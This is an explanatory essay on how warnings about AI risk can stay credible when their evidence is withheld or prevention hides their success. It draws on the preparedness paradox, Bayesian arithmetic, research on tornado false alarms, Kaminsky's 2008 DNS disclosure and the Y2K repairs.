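# Keeping AI risk warnings credible when the evidence cannot be shown and successes leave no trace

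## Why a sound warning can look like a false one

People and institutions that warn of risks from artificial intelligence (AI) often cannot earn trust in the usual way, by publishing their evidence and waiting for events to prove them right. Some of the evidence would help attackers if it were published. And when people act on a warning, the harm may never come, which makes the warning look mistaken. Weather forecasters, epidemiologists, intelligence services and computer security researchers have all faced at least one of these problems, and most of the experience of staying credible despite them comes from their work.

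On 8 July 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky announced that he had found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns a website's name into the numerical address of a computer. An attacker could use the flaw to send people who typed in their bank's address to a fake site. Kaminsky planned to withhold the details for 30 days while the world's server operators installed repairs, according to CircleID's *Day 30*. He had good reason to, because the flaw was easy to explain. Paul Vixie, whose organisation made the most widely used DNS software, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* that Kaminsky needed only 20 seconds to explain it. An attacker would not have needed much longer to understand it. But outsiders heard him warn of a catastrophe without describing it, and some competitors and bystanders called him a liar, according to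 Bitdefender's *On The Cost of 5 Minutes Of Fame*.

Successful prevention can also make a sound warning look false. Vaccination made measles so rare that few American adults remember seeing a child die of it, and parents who have never seen the disease can easily conclude that the vaccine is unnecessary. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), gives the example of the Titanic's captain, who is blamed for hitting the iceberg but would have got little credit for steering round it. Tabarrok's "prophet's paradox" is that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. Tabarrok argues that this gives politicians more reason to deal with emergencies than to avoid them.

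### Two paradoxes with similar names

This second difficulty is usually called the preparedness paradox, the tendency to judge a danger small because preparation kept the damage small. General Omar Bradley used the phrase differently at a congressional hearing in July 1949, for a dilemma of military budgets in which full preparation might bankrupt the country and anything less might leave the army unable to do its job. Day and Dennis, in *How firms can overcome the paradox of preparedness*, use nearly the same words for credible warnings that lead to no action. Their example is a 2015 report to New Zealand's companies on how a pandemic could break their supply chains. Neither government nor business made noticeable changes.

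The present meaning spread with COVID-19. In March 2020 *The Paradox of Preparation*, a post on the blog kottke.org, collected versions of the idea from people arguing for early closures. The physician James Hamblin, for example, wrote that if shutdowns worked perfectly, they would seem in retrospect like totally unnecessary overreactions. In Germany the idea was called the "prevention paradox", and the virologist Christian Drosten told the Guardian that it kept him awake at night (Deutscher Präventionstag, *Germany’s leading coronavirus expert Christian Drosten on the ‘prevention paradox’*, 2020).

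The London epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had already been using the name "prevention paradox" since 1981 for a different idea, about who benefits from prevention. Rose (1985) explained in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that a measure can do a great deal for a population and still do very little for each person who takes part, since most of them would have stayed well anyway. Part of the reason is that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Rose illustrated this with figures for Down's syndrome, in which the risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13 to 35 per 1,000 for mothers of 40 and over. But the younger group had 78% of all births and therefore 51% of the affected children, compared with 13% of the affected children for the older group.

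Rose's paradox would remain even if everyone knew exactly how many deaths seat belts prevent, because most people who buckle up would still never need to. The preparedness paradox is a mistake, and it would disappear if people could see the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the preventive action. Rose touched on it once, when he remarked that doctors who practise prevention have few grateful patients because "success is marked by a non-event". But his main problem was how to motivate people who stand to gain little, and better evidence about the danger would not solve that.

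### How far an unseen warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much a warning should change the belief of someone who cannot inspect the grounds for it. The listener needs a starting estimate of the danger and some idea of the warner's habits. Suppose the danger has a 20% chance of being real, and the warner speaks up 90% of the time when a danger is real and 30% of the time when it is not. The 30% includes honest mistakes as well as exaggeration and self-interest.

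Now imagine 1,000 situations of this kind. In 200 of them the danger is real, and the warner warns in 180. In the other 800 there is no danger, and the warner warns in 240. That makes 420 warnings, of which 180 are about something real:

P(danger | warning) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

So the listener should take the warning seriously, since it more than doubles the estimated chance of danger, but should still think it somewhat more likely than not that there is no danger. The size of the increase depends on how often the warner raises the alarm when there is danger compared with when there is none, here 90% to 30%. A warner who raised the alarm 90% of the time in both cases would leave the listener's estimate at 20%, however expert or sincere the warner was.

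An outside reviewer can lower the 30% by stopping or exposing many of the baseless warnings. The reviewer is a body independent of the warner that sees the withheld evidence and reports publicly on what it supports. If checking cuts the 30% to 5%, baseless warnings fall from 240 to 40, and belief after a warning rises to 180 out of 220, or about 82%, even though the listener still hasn't seen any of the evidence. The reviewer doesn't have to be perfect. If a strict reviewer also blocked a third of the sound warnings, cutting the 90% to 60%, belief in the warnings that got through would be 75%, although blocking sound warnings might do great harm. A reviewer who approves every warning adds nothing, because the 30% stays the same.

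### What a quiet outcome shows

Suppose the listener now thinks there is a 43% chance that the danger is real, people take precautions, and nothing happens. That outcome was certain if there was no danger. If the danger was real, the chance of that outcome depends on how well the precautions worked.

The first case is good precautions, which make a quiet outcome 90% likely even when the danger is real. Of the 180 sound warnings, 162 end quietly, as do all 240 baseless ones. After a quiet outcome, a listener should therefore put the chance that the danger was real at 162 out of 402, or about 40%, down from about 43% before the outcome was known. A listener who assumes that prevention did nothing, and that a real danger would have ended quietly only 10% of the time, expects 18 sound warnings among 258 quiet outcomes and puts the chance at about 7%.

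| How often the warner warns when there is no danger | Belief after the warning | Belief after quiet, if precautions worked | Belief after quiet, if precautions did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (unchecked) | 43% | 40% | 7% |
| 5% (checked) | 82% | 80% | 31% |

Both listeners heard the same warning, saw the same outcome and applied the same rule correctly, but they assumed different chances of quiet given a real danger. The preparedness paradox is an error about that chance. The opposite error is also possible. If the precautions were useless, the listener who stays at 40% is too credulous. Someone who has no idea whether the precautions worked, and so gives each possibility a 50% chance, should end at about 27%.

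The same arithmetic makes the false alarm ratio a misleading score for warners when precautions can prevent the event. Forecasters often use this ratio, which is the share of issued warnings that the event does not follow. (The 30% above is instead the share of danger-free situations in which the warner warns.) For the unchecked warner, the ratio is 258 out of 420, or 61%, with useless precautions and 402 out of 420, or 96%, with good ones, though the warner's judgment is the same. The extra 144 quiet outcomes are cases where precautions prevented the event. Strictly, a false alarm is a warning after which the event does not happen for some other reason, and the ratio cannot separate false alarms from prevented events. This problem does not arise with tornadoes, because nobody can prevent them.

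Warners seem to know that people will judge them by the outcome. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years and could recommend a $10 billion vaccine. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 under their own names and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. In another, 500 AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely, moderate one. The fear has some basis, since participants, including a sample of judges and lawyers, found a warning less justifiable when the harm had not occurred. These studies used imagined situations, and the gap in the virus study is well under one point, so the size of the effect in real institutions is unknown.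 The direction still matters, because reluctance to warn makes silence less reassuring. In the illustration above, a listener who hears no warning can lower their estimate of the risk from 20% to about 3%. If fear of blame cut the chance of a warning when the danger is real from 90% to 50%, silence would lower the estimate only to about 15%.

### Warnings that no outcome can refute

This gives warners a defence against the charge of having cried wolf, but the defence can be abused. In April 2021, during the pandemic, Germany passed the "federal emergency brake", a law that imposed closures where infections were high. Modellers had forecast six-figure daily infections, and when the forecasts did not come true, defenders of the law pointed to the prevention paradox. The German philosopher Markus Gabriel (2021), in *Das Präventionsparadox-Paradox*, distinguished this argument from Rose's and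 called it pseudoscience. He wrote that it explains nothing because it can always be applied. Under this argument, the absence of catastrophe counts as proof that the measures worked and never as a sign that they were unnecessary. In his view it also protects bad models, because a failed forecast no longer counts as a failure and nobody revises the assumptions behind it.

Gabriel is right that the paradox doesn't prove a warning was sound, and Bayes' rule makes his complaint exact. Belief in the warning is 43% before the outcome is known, so the beliefs that could follow, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must also average 43%. With good precautions, 18 of the 420 warnings end in harm, which would raise belief to 100%, and 402 end in quiet, which lowers it to 40%. If harm would count in favour of the warning, quiet must count against it, at least a little. A warner who treats both as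 confirmation breaks Bayes' rule. One who insists that prevention was bound to succeed is assuming a 100% chance of quiet whether or not the danger was real, so quiet is no evidence either way.

Quiet alone does not show that the danger was small. Concluding that a warning was exaggerated requires the same missing number as concluding that prevention worked, so either conclusion needs evidence on that number. Gabriel tries to provide some in his essay, pointing out that infections were also falling in Italy, Spain and Switzerland, where a German law could have had no effect. He was in effect using those countries as a comparison group, meaning people, firms or countries that did little to prevent the harm and whose outcomes help to show what prevention achieved. The comparison is rough, because those countries had restrictions and vaccination campaigns of their own, but it is the right kind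 of argument. In the illustration, if a comparison group took no precautions and also stayed quiet, the listener's estimate would fall from 40% to about 6%. Serious harm in that group would be almost conclusive evidence that the warner was right.

When everyone prepares for a disaster, there may be no unprepared group to show what the preparation prevented. *The world keeps getting saved and you don't notice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people mistake prevented disasters for imaginary ones. In its AI example, some people see that chatbots already refuse to explain how to build bombs and conclude that the problem of making AI systems behave as intended was exaggerated, though the refusal is itself the result of work. A commenter asked how anyone could know that the year 2000 computer bug was a prevented disaster. A few big failures among unprepared systems would have shown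 what the repairs had prevented elsewhere; without them, the commenter had to allow that much of the effort was waste. The post's author replied that the scale of the response was a fair but harder question, and that the post was aimed at people who think the problem was made up. This distinction is reasonable but concedes a lot, since claiming that the danger was real is much weaker than claiming that it justified what was spent on it.

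A warner can also make the claim testable by attaching a probability to it. Kat Woods, in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, urges listeners not to write off someone who gave a low probability just because nothing happened. That is plainly correct for a single warning, but a long record can be evidence against the estimates. If 20 separate warnings each carried a sound 5% estimate, there would be about a 36% chance that none of the predicted events happened, so their absence would prove little. For 100 such warnings the chance is 0.6%, and a listener could fairly decide that the estimates were too high, unless prevention accounts for the difference. Stating the probability also seems to help with trust. Caviola and colleagues found that people thought better of a warner whose risk did not materialise if the warner had said how likely it was.

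### Questions to ask of a warning

Five questions follow from this, and the DNS flaw of 2008 shows how they work on a real case.

- What did the warner claim? Kaminsky claimed a flaw in the design of DNS itself, so that it affected the products of many makers at once. That is specific enough to be wrong.
- What did the warner withhold, and until when? He held back the mechanism, for a planned 30 days. This was coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can repair a flaw first and publishing the details later. A computer emergency team had contacted roughly 150 software makers before the announcement.
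- Who checked? Vixie and other DNS experts knew the details. Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, the most vocal of the doubters, withdrew his criticism after Kaminsky explained the research to him by telephone. People who knew nothing of the details had indirect evidence too. David Dagon, a researcher at Georgia Tech whom Kaminsky had briefed, argued that the world's DNS makers would hardly all have issued repairs at the same moment for no reason.
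- What would have counted against the warning? Some sceptics suspected that Kaminsky had repackaged older attacks. He had promised to present the details at the Black Hat security conference in August, and a talk with nothing new in it would have proved them right.
- What happened to trust? Ptacek's change of mind brought round the loudest critic within days, but some security professionals went on objecting to the secrecy, as eWeek reported. Then another researcher, Halvar Flake, published a guess at the flaw, and Ptacek's own firm confirmed it in a post that it put up by mistake and quickly took down. The secret had lasted 13 days of the planned 30.

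## Tornado warnings and what false alarms do to trust

In 1984 the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published a book of laboratory experiments on how a false alarm affects people's response to the next warning. He told volunteers that an electric shock was coming, called it off and later threatened them again, while instruments recorded bodily signs of fear such as a faster heartbeat. After a cancelled threat, people reacted less to the next one. This is the cry-wolf effect, a fall in trust or in protective action caused by earlier false alarms. According to Brenda Mackie's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Breznitz also thought that people who act on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it.

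The sociologist Thomas Drabek objected that Breznitz's work left out the social setting and the news media, as Barnes (2006) notes in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*. A laboratory volunteer has only the experimenter's word to go on, while someone who hears a tornado siren can look at the sky, turn on the television or see what the neighbours are doing. Breznitz also measured mainly fear, and a person who is less afraid at the tenth siren than at the first can still take shelter.

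Tornado warnings in the United States offer a better test. About 1,200 tornadoes strike the country each year, and the National Weather Service checks whether a tornado followed each warning. Precautions cannot prevent a tornado, so they cannot explain why one did not occur. About three quarters of the warnings are not followed by a tornado in the warned area at the warned time, so there are many false alarms to study.

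### Two ways to count false alarms

Forecasters sort each case into one of four categories, depending on whether they warned and whether a tornado came. The numbers below, for 10,000 threatening storms, are invented but roughly match the national record, in which forecasters warn of about seven in ten tornadoes.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 70 hits | 210 false alarms |
| No warning | 30 missed events | 9,690 quiet storms |

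The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were false, here 210 out of 280, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless storms that drew a warning, here 210 out of 9,900, or about 2%. Even specialists sometimes write "rate" when they mean the ratio, but the two can differ widely. These forecasters issue no warning for 98% of harmless storms, yet three quarters of their warnings are false alarms because harmless storms are so much more common than tornadoes. If tornadoes were ten times rarer and the forecasters just as skilled, the false alarm rate would stay at about 2% and the ratio would rise to about 97%.

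Forecasters can lower the false alarm ratio by warning only when they are more confident, but then more tornadoes strike without warning. After a survey suggested that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, the Weather Service put more weight on avoiding false alarms. The ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the share of tornadoes with a warning fell from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. For every 100 tornadoes, that works out to roughly 67 fewer false alarms and 17 more missed tornadoes. An emergency manager in Minnesota told the paper that not all of the missed tornadoes were a cause for concern, since the hardest to catch were the small, weak ones. That is still a large increase in missed tornadoes, and whether it made warnings more credible depends on how strong the cry-wolf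 effect is.

### Deaths, telephone interviews and surveys

People do not always take shelter, even after a good warning. LeClerc (2014) recounts in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* that a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, although the warnings were timely and accurate. If false alarms are part of the reason people don't take shelter, tornadoes should kill more people where false alarms are more common.

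*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, allowing for factors such as tornado strength and warning lead time. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. This is the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, because it concerns deaths and injuries rather than opinions. But nobody observed whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as having more people living in mobile homes.

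For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 storms between 2008 and 2010 to find out what they had done. They also asked how frequent false alarms were in each person's area, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"). 64.8% answered 1 or 2, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings had been false alarms. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between respondents, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict the answers.

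An actual false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds that someone had taken any protective action. The ratio people believed to be true made no measurable difference. This is strange, because mistrust should work through what people believe. Residents may learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, or the counties may have differed in some other way. The second explanation is a serious possibility because 17 storms in 17 counties give at most 17 different values of the ratio, however many people were surveyed. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

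In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a survey to study trust directly. They linked both false alarms and missed events to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond to future warnings. A forecaster who withholds warnings to avoid false alarms can therefore lose trust by missing tornadoes. Respondents were reacting to hypothetical tornadoes, though, so the study is evidence about trust and intentions more than about behaviour.

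The largest of these studies found no cry-wolf effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys with 4,162 residents of 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. On average, people estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39%, but the actual average for their counties was 87% to 88%. Their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual ratios. The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action after a past warning, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

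The margins of error in Lim and colleagues' surveys allow at most a 6% fall in the odds of taking action when the false alarm ratio is ten percentage points higher, so a small sample does not explain why their results differ from those of Trainor and colleagues. When asked about false alarms in general, about 58% of Lim and colleagues' respondents said that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess future warnings. Respondents mainly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm. Lim and colleagues concluded that a forecaster who is unsure whether to issue a warning should issue it.

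Research on other hazards is just as divided. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in the Japanese region of Kyushu, also found no significant relation between the actual and perceived false alarm ratios, but people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* covers 419 people in Chiba, near Tokyo, during a tropical storm in 2023. It matched respondents who were alike in other ways and found that the perceived ratio had no significant effect on any kind of protective action.

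### Close calls

Some of the confusion arises because people mean different things by "false alarm." If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, or shortly after the warning expires, the Weather Service counts a false alarm. Someone who watched it pass may well think the warning was right. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them spoke of being lied to. For 7% it meant a test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false tornado alarm.

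Barnes surveyed people living on floodplains in Denver about flash flood warnings, and 419 (16.5%) replied. Of these, 78% wanted more warnings even if that meant more false alarms or close calls, and 77% disagreed that one or two such events would reduce their confidence. Barnes warned that what people say they will do can differ from what they do. Better evidence comes from two hurricanes in 1996, Bertha and Fran. Officials ordered evacuations in both North and South Carolina, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unneeded evacuations had not deterred South Carolinians from evacuating again. They treated the official order as one consideration among several and intended to weigh their own circumstances again next time.

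This tolerance is reasonable, because a hurricane that lands in the next state shows that the forecasters had detected a real danger, while a siren that goes off by mistake shows only that the siren is unreliable. In Carnation, a Washington State town below a dam, the warning siren gave eight false alarms in four years. A crew working on the system accidentally set off the first one, which lasted more than 40 minutes. Nautilus reports that residents were left stressed and anxious. Barnes and several colleagues later proposed rating warnings on a scale from accurate to wrong, with close calls in between. Only what people believe happened can affect their trust, so a forecaster who explains afterwards why the tornado did not come may be able to show them that an apparent blunder was a close call. Mackie gives agencies the same advice, arguing that people who understand a false alarm usually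 respond just as well to the next warning.

### Why the findings conflict

The studies measure different things. Deaths depend on housing, the time of day and the storm's strength as well as on trust. Surveys of intentions show what people would like to think they would do. People's memories of what they did in a past storm are closer to behaviour, but they are also unreliable.

The perceived false alarm ratio is a particularly poor guide to what false alarms cause, because taking shelter can itself make people perceive more false alarms. A person who goes to the basement at every warning will remember the wasted trips, while a neighbour who ignores the warnings may never notice that no tornado came. The person who takes shelter would then report both more false alarms and more protective action, which is what Lim and colleagues found. Residents also have few warnings to judge by. The average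 county in the surveys had 12 or 13 in five years, so one more or one fewer tornado changes its actual ratio by about eight percentage points.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) reports one in which members of the British public played an online game of ten seasons. Each season they received 500 points and a forecast, and said how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. A forecast of 60% or more came with a warning. For nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, a second received forecasts with many false alarms, and a third received forecasts that missed many events. The forecasts were designed so that about 57% of the second group's warnings would be false alarms, compared with 28% in the accurate group.

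People who had lived through many false alarms then offered less for protection after a warning, but this cry-wolf effect was small compared with the effect of the probability in the forecast. Missed events made people spend more on protection, even when there was a warning, although Ripberger and colleagues had linked missed events to lower trust and weaker intentions to respond. The two results are compatible if people who stop trusting the forecaster buy protection just in case.

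| Study | What it measured | Do false alarms reduce protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | deaths and injuries, 1986–2004 | yes, judging by casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | reported action soon after 17 storms | yes for the actual ratio, no for the perceived one |
| Ripberger and colleagues | trust and intended response | yes, through lower trust |
| Lim and colleagues | recalled action, four surveys | no |
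| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | choices in a randomised game | yes, but only a little |

On balance, the cry-wolf effect is probably real but modest. No study here shows people ignoring warnings altogether, even where seven in eight were false alarms.

### When a warning is worth acting on

A high false alarm ratio need not mean that the forecasters are bad at their job. Suppose protection costs C, and without it the person would suffer a loss L if the event came. Protection costs C whether or not the event comes. Going without costs L with probability p, which is p × L on average. So protection pays when p × L is larger than C, or

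p > C / L

Under the cost-loss rule, people should act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, it is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. A warning at 11% is then good advice, even though 89 out of 100 such warnings will be false alarms.

In a hypothetical period of 1,000 days, protection costs $100 a day and prevents a loss of $1,000 if the event happens. The forecaster's probabilities are accurate. The chance of the event is 1% on 800 days, 15% on 100 days, 25% on 60 days and 50% on 40 days, so about 58 events happen in all. The table shows what happens if everyone acts on every warning.

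| Warn when the probability is at least | Warnings | False alarm ratio | Missed events | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 75% | 8 | $28,000 |
| 20% | 100 | 65% | 23 | $33,000 |
| 50% | 40 | 50% | 38 | $42,000 |
| never | 0 | – | 58 | $58,000 |

The warning policy with the lowest total losses for the public also has the highest false alarm ratio, 75%, the same as American tornado warnings. A forecaster who waited for even odds before warning, in order to look more reliable, would increase those losses by half.

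The calculation assumes that false alarms don't change how often people heed warnings. If they make people heed fewer, the stricter 20% policy could become the better one. Compared with never warning, full compliance saves $30,000 under the 10% policy and $25,000 under the 20% policy, so the stricter policy is better only if people heed its warnings more than 1.2 times as often. If they heed 60% of warnings under the 10% policy, they would have to heed more than 72% under the 20% policy. If Trainor and colleagues' estimate for protective action of any kind is right, cutting the false alarm ratio by ten points would raise compliance from 60% to only about 65%. Their larger estimate, for taking shelter as opposed to doing nothing, would raise it to about 71%, almost enough to break even. Lim and colleagues found that the actual ratio had no effect, which would mean no gain. Simmons and Sutter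 used a different method and also found the trade-off close to break-even. They estimated that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

The rule also applies to the warnings that forecasters gave up between 2011 and 2015. If we take the Monitor's figures at face value, a tornado would have followed about one in five of them. Dropping them made sense only if the burden of responding to a warning was more than a fifth of the harm that responding would prevent. That seems unlikely when a few minutes in a basement can save a life. However, the chance that a tornado hits any particular house in the warned area is far lower than one in five, and many of the missed tornadoes were weak.

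### Stating the probability

A single warning threshold cannot suit everyone, because a family with a basement can shelter with almost no trouble, while people in a mobile home have to leave it and drive somewhere safer. But tornado warnings are all-or-nothing. If forecasters also stated the probability of a tornado, each household could weigh it against the trouble of taking shelter.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether ordinary people can use such numbers. In the experiment, which LeClerc's dissertation describes in detail, university students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so under the cost-loss rule a player should salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer gave advice, and the researchers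 varied how readily it recommended salt. Every version had 18 freezing nights, so a reader can calculate what a player would pay by always following the advice.

| Computer advised salt at | Nights with advice to salt | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Cost of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
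| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

Among the 354 students in the analysis, trust rose from 2.33 to 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 6 as false alarms became rarer. But students followed the advice most at the 20% and 30% settings and less at both extremes, including the setting with the fewest false alarms. Cutting the false alarm ratio from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

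Showing the probability of frost next to the advice worked better than advice alone. At the 20% setting, the average expected cost of a decision was $1,084 with only a temperature forecast, $1,050 with advice alone, and $991 with both advice and the probability. Perfect use of the probabilities would have cost $920. Advice alone therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between the temperature forecast and perfect use, while advice with the probability closed more than half. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more often.

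Choosing whether to salt roads for small cash prizes is very different from responding to a tornado warning, and students are used to numbers. But Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found something similar in the general public. Their participants kept paying more for protection when the stated probability was higher, even after a long run of false alarms. It takes a long series of 25% forecasts to show whether that number is accurate, because a single night without a tornado can't refute it.

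### Warnings without a long record

Warnings about AI have no such series. Critics already accuse AI researchers of crying wolf, based on a few cases that differ in almost every respect. That is too few to settle the charge. Suppose one warner's alarms are right 25% of the time and another's only 5% of the time, and nobody takes precautions. After three warnings, the better warner has a 42% chance of having been wrong every time, and the worse one has an 86% chance. It takes about ten warnings in a row without an event before such a record is ten times as likely to come from the worse warner as from the better one. By then the technology would probably have changed so much that the early warnings would be weak evidence about the later ones. AI warnings also often have no date, so it may never be clear whether one was a false alarm.

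The cost-loss rule still applies to AI warnings, since it works for a single decision as well as for repeated ones. If a harm would be far worse than the precaution, a warning can be justified at a probability of a few per cent, and most such warnings will be followed by no harm even if they are sound. The rule is harder to apply to AI, because forecasters have decades of records showing how often a certain kind of storm produces a tornado, whereas the probability of an AI disaster is a matter of judgment. A household that shelters from a tornado protects itself, but a company that delays an AI model bears the cost of a precaution that mostly protects others. An outsider who calls for the delay bears none of that cost, so listeners have reason to ask whether the warner has considered it at all.

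Explaining a false alarm afterwards and stating a probability beforehand should help people who warn about AI risks as much as they help forecasters. Secrecy makes the explanation harder, because people who cannot see why a danger failed to appear cannot tell a close call from a malfunction. A third of Trainor and colleagues' respondents thought of false alarms as warnings without good cause, even though those warnings came from a public agency with nothing to sell. A company that warns about its own product can expect more suspicion. Early mistakes may also be especially damaging. In another of LeClerc's experiments, people who started with poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

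The most important difference may be that people in tornado country know tornadoes are real. Every spring some warnings come true, and people see the wreckage on television. That probably helps explain why they tolerate so many false alarms. Warnings of an AI catastrophe have no such hits to offset the false alarms, and the public has few ways to check the danger for itself. In both respects, the public is more like Breznitz's volunteers, who expected a shock because the experimenter told them one was coming, than like people in tornado country.

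## The year 2000 computer bug

In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, aged 104, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds. As Thomas explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), computers commonly stored only the last two digits of each year. Bandar was born in 1888, so subtracting the two-digit years gave her age as 92 − 88 = 4. Programmers began leaving out the century in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was very expensive, and continued long after it became cheap. In 2000 the same shortcut would cause errors in almost any calculation that used dates. A program that correctly calculated the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999 would get 00 − 65 = −65 a year later. A credit card valid until 2000 would seem to have expired long ago, because 00 is smaller than 99.

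Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs for the year 2000 bug, or Y2K. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that there had never been any danger. Y2K is now a standard example of the preparedness paradox, but economists and programmers still disagree about whether it is a good one.

The computer scientist Robert Bemer tried to raise the alarm in 1971, when there seemed to be plenty of time. The industry began to pay attention in 1993, after Peter de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the magazine Computerworld. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan warned President Clinton that the computer could become "the curse of the age", as the historian Zachary Loeb recounts in the Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* (2019). By February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem was calling Y2K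 a "worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

Survivalists and some religious groups went much further and expected civilisation to collapse. Television reporters talked of nuclear bombs going off on their own, and salesmen offered survival kits. About a year before the date, 59% of respondents to a Time and CNN poll said they were somewhat or very concerned. But in KSJD's *Y2K* (2024), a radio interview, Loeb says that by the start of 1999 computer specialists and the officials working on the problem had come to expect only minor disruption. They were right, but people remember the apocalyptic forecasts.

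Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report, puts American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, but also cites estimates of up to $225 billion. It cites worldwide estimates of $320 billion from a research firm and $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist. Many organisations budgeted about a dollar for each line of code. Some of the money went on new computers that firms would eventually have bought anyway.

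### What tests and failures showed

The simplest way to test for the bug was to set a computer's clock forward. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the payroll time clocks failed. When a Swedish nuclear utility did the same in 1998, the reactor's computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. Thomas, who collected these cases, had run the accounting firm Deloitte's international Y2K business, so he had a stake in the work's reputation. But Chrysler's chairman and the ministry gave their own accounts of the faults.

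Dramatic examples are weak evidence of how common the faults were. Their frequency was hardest to judge in embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and factory machines. One of the few useful counts came from the food company Kraft, which tested 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault. The table compares Kraft's result with broader estimates that Thomas and the Senate committee report.

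| Source of the figure | Share of devices with a date fault | Faults this would mean among 832 devices |
|---|---|---|
| British government report, citing 1997 research | about 5% | 42 |
| Forecasts in late 1998 and early 1999 | 2–3% | 17–25 |
| Kraft's own tests | about 0.4% | 3 |
| Analysis of tests in late 1999 | 0.001% | fewer than 0.01 |

The figures are not strictly comparable because the devices differed, but the highest is 5,000 times the lowest, and the early estimates were far too pessimistic. The three faults at Kraft still mattered. The company treated every controller as critical because a faulty one could leave food undercooked.

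Some faults occurred despite the repairs. In the last days of 1999, card machines across Britain began rejecting valid cards because they looked four working days ahead and could not handle the year 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. On 1 January, 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a botched repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if a film had been rented for 100 years. Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, but the Senate committee describes most faults at nuclear plants as glitches in monitoring and other non-critical systems.

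The committee knew of hundreds of failures and found that none had caused serious disruption. It still judged the spending necessary, because evidence from 1998 and early 1999 had made the risks of doing less look too great. This reasoning defends the decision based on what people knew at the time, but it does not show how much harm the repairs prevented. The committee was also not an outside reviewer, since it had spent nearly two years urging everyone to make repairs.

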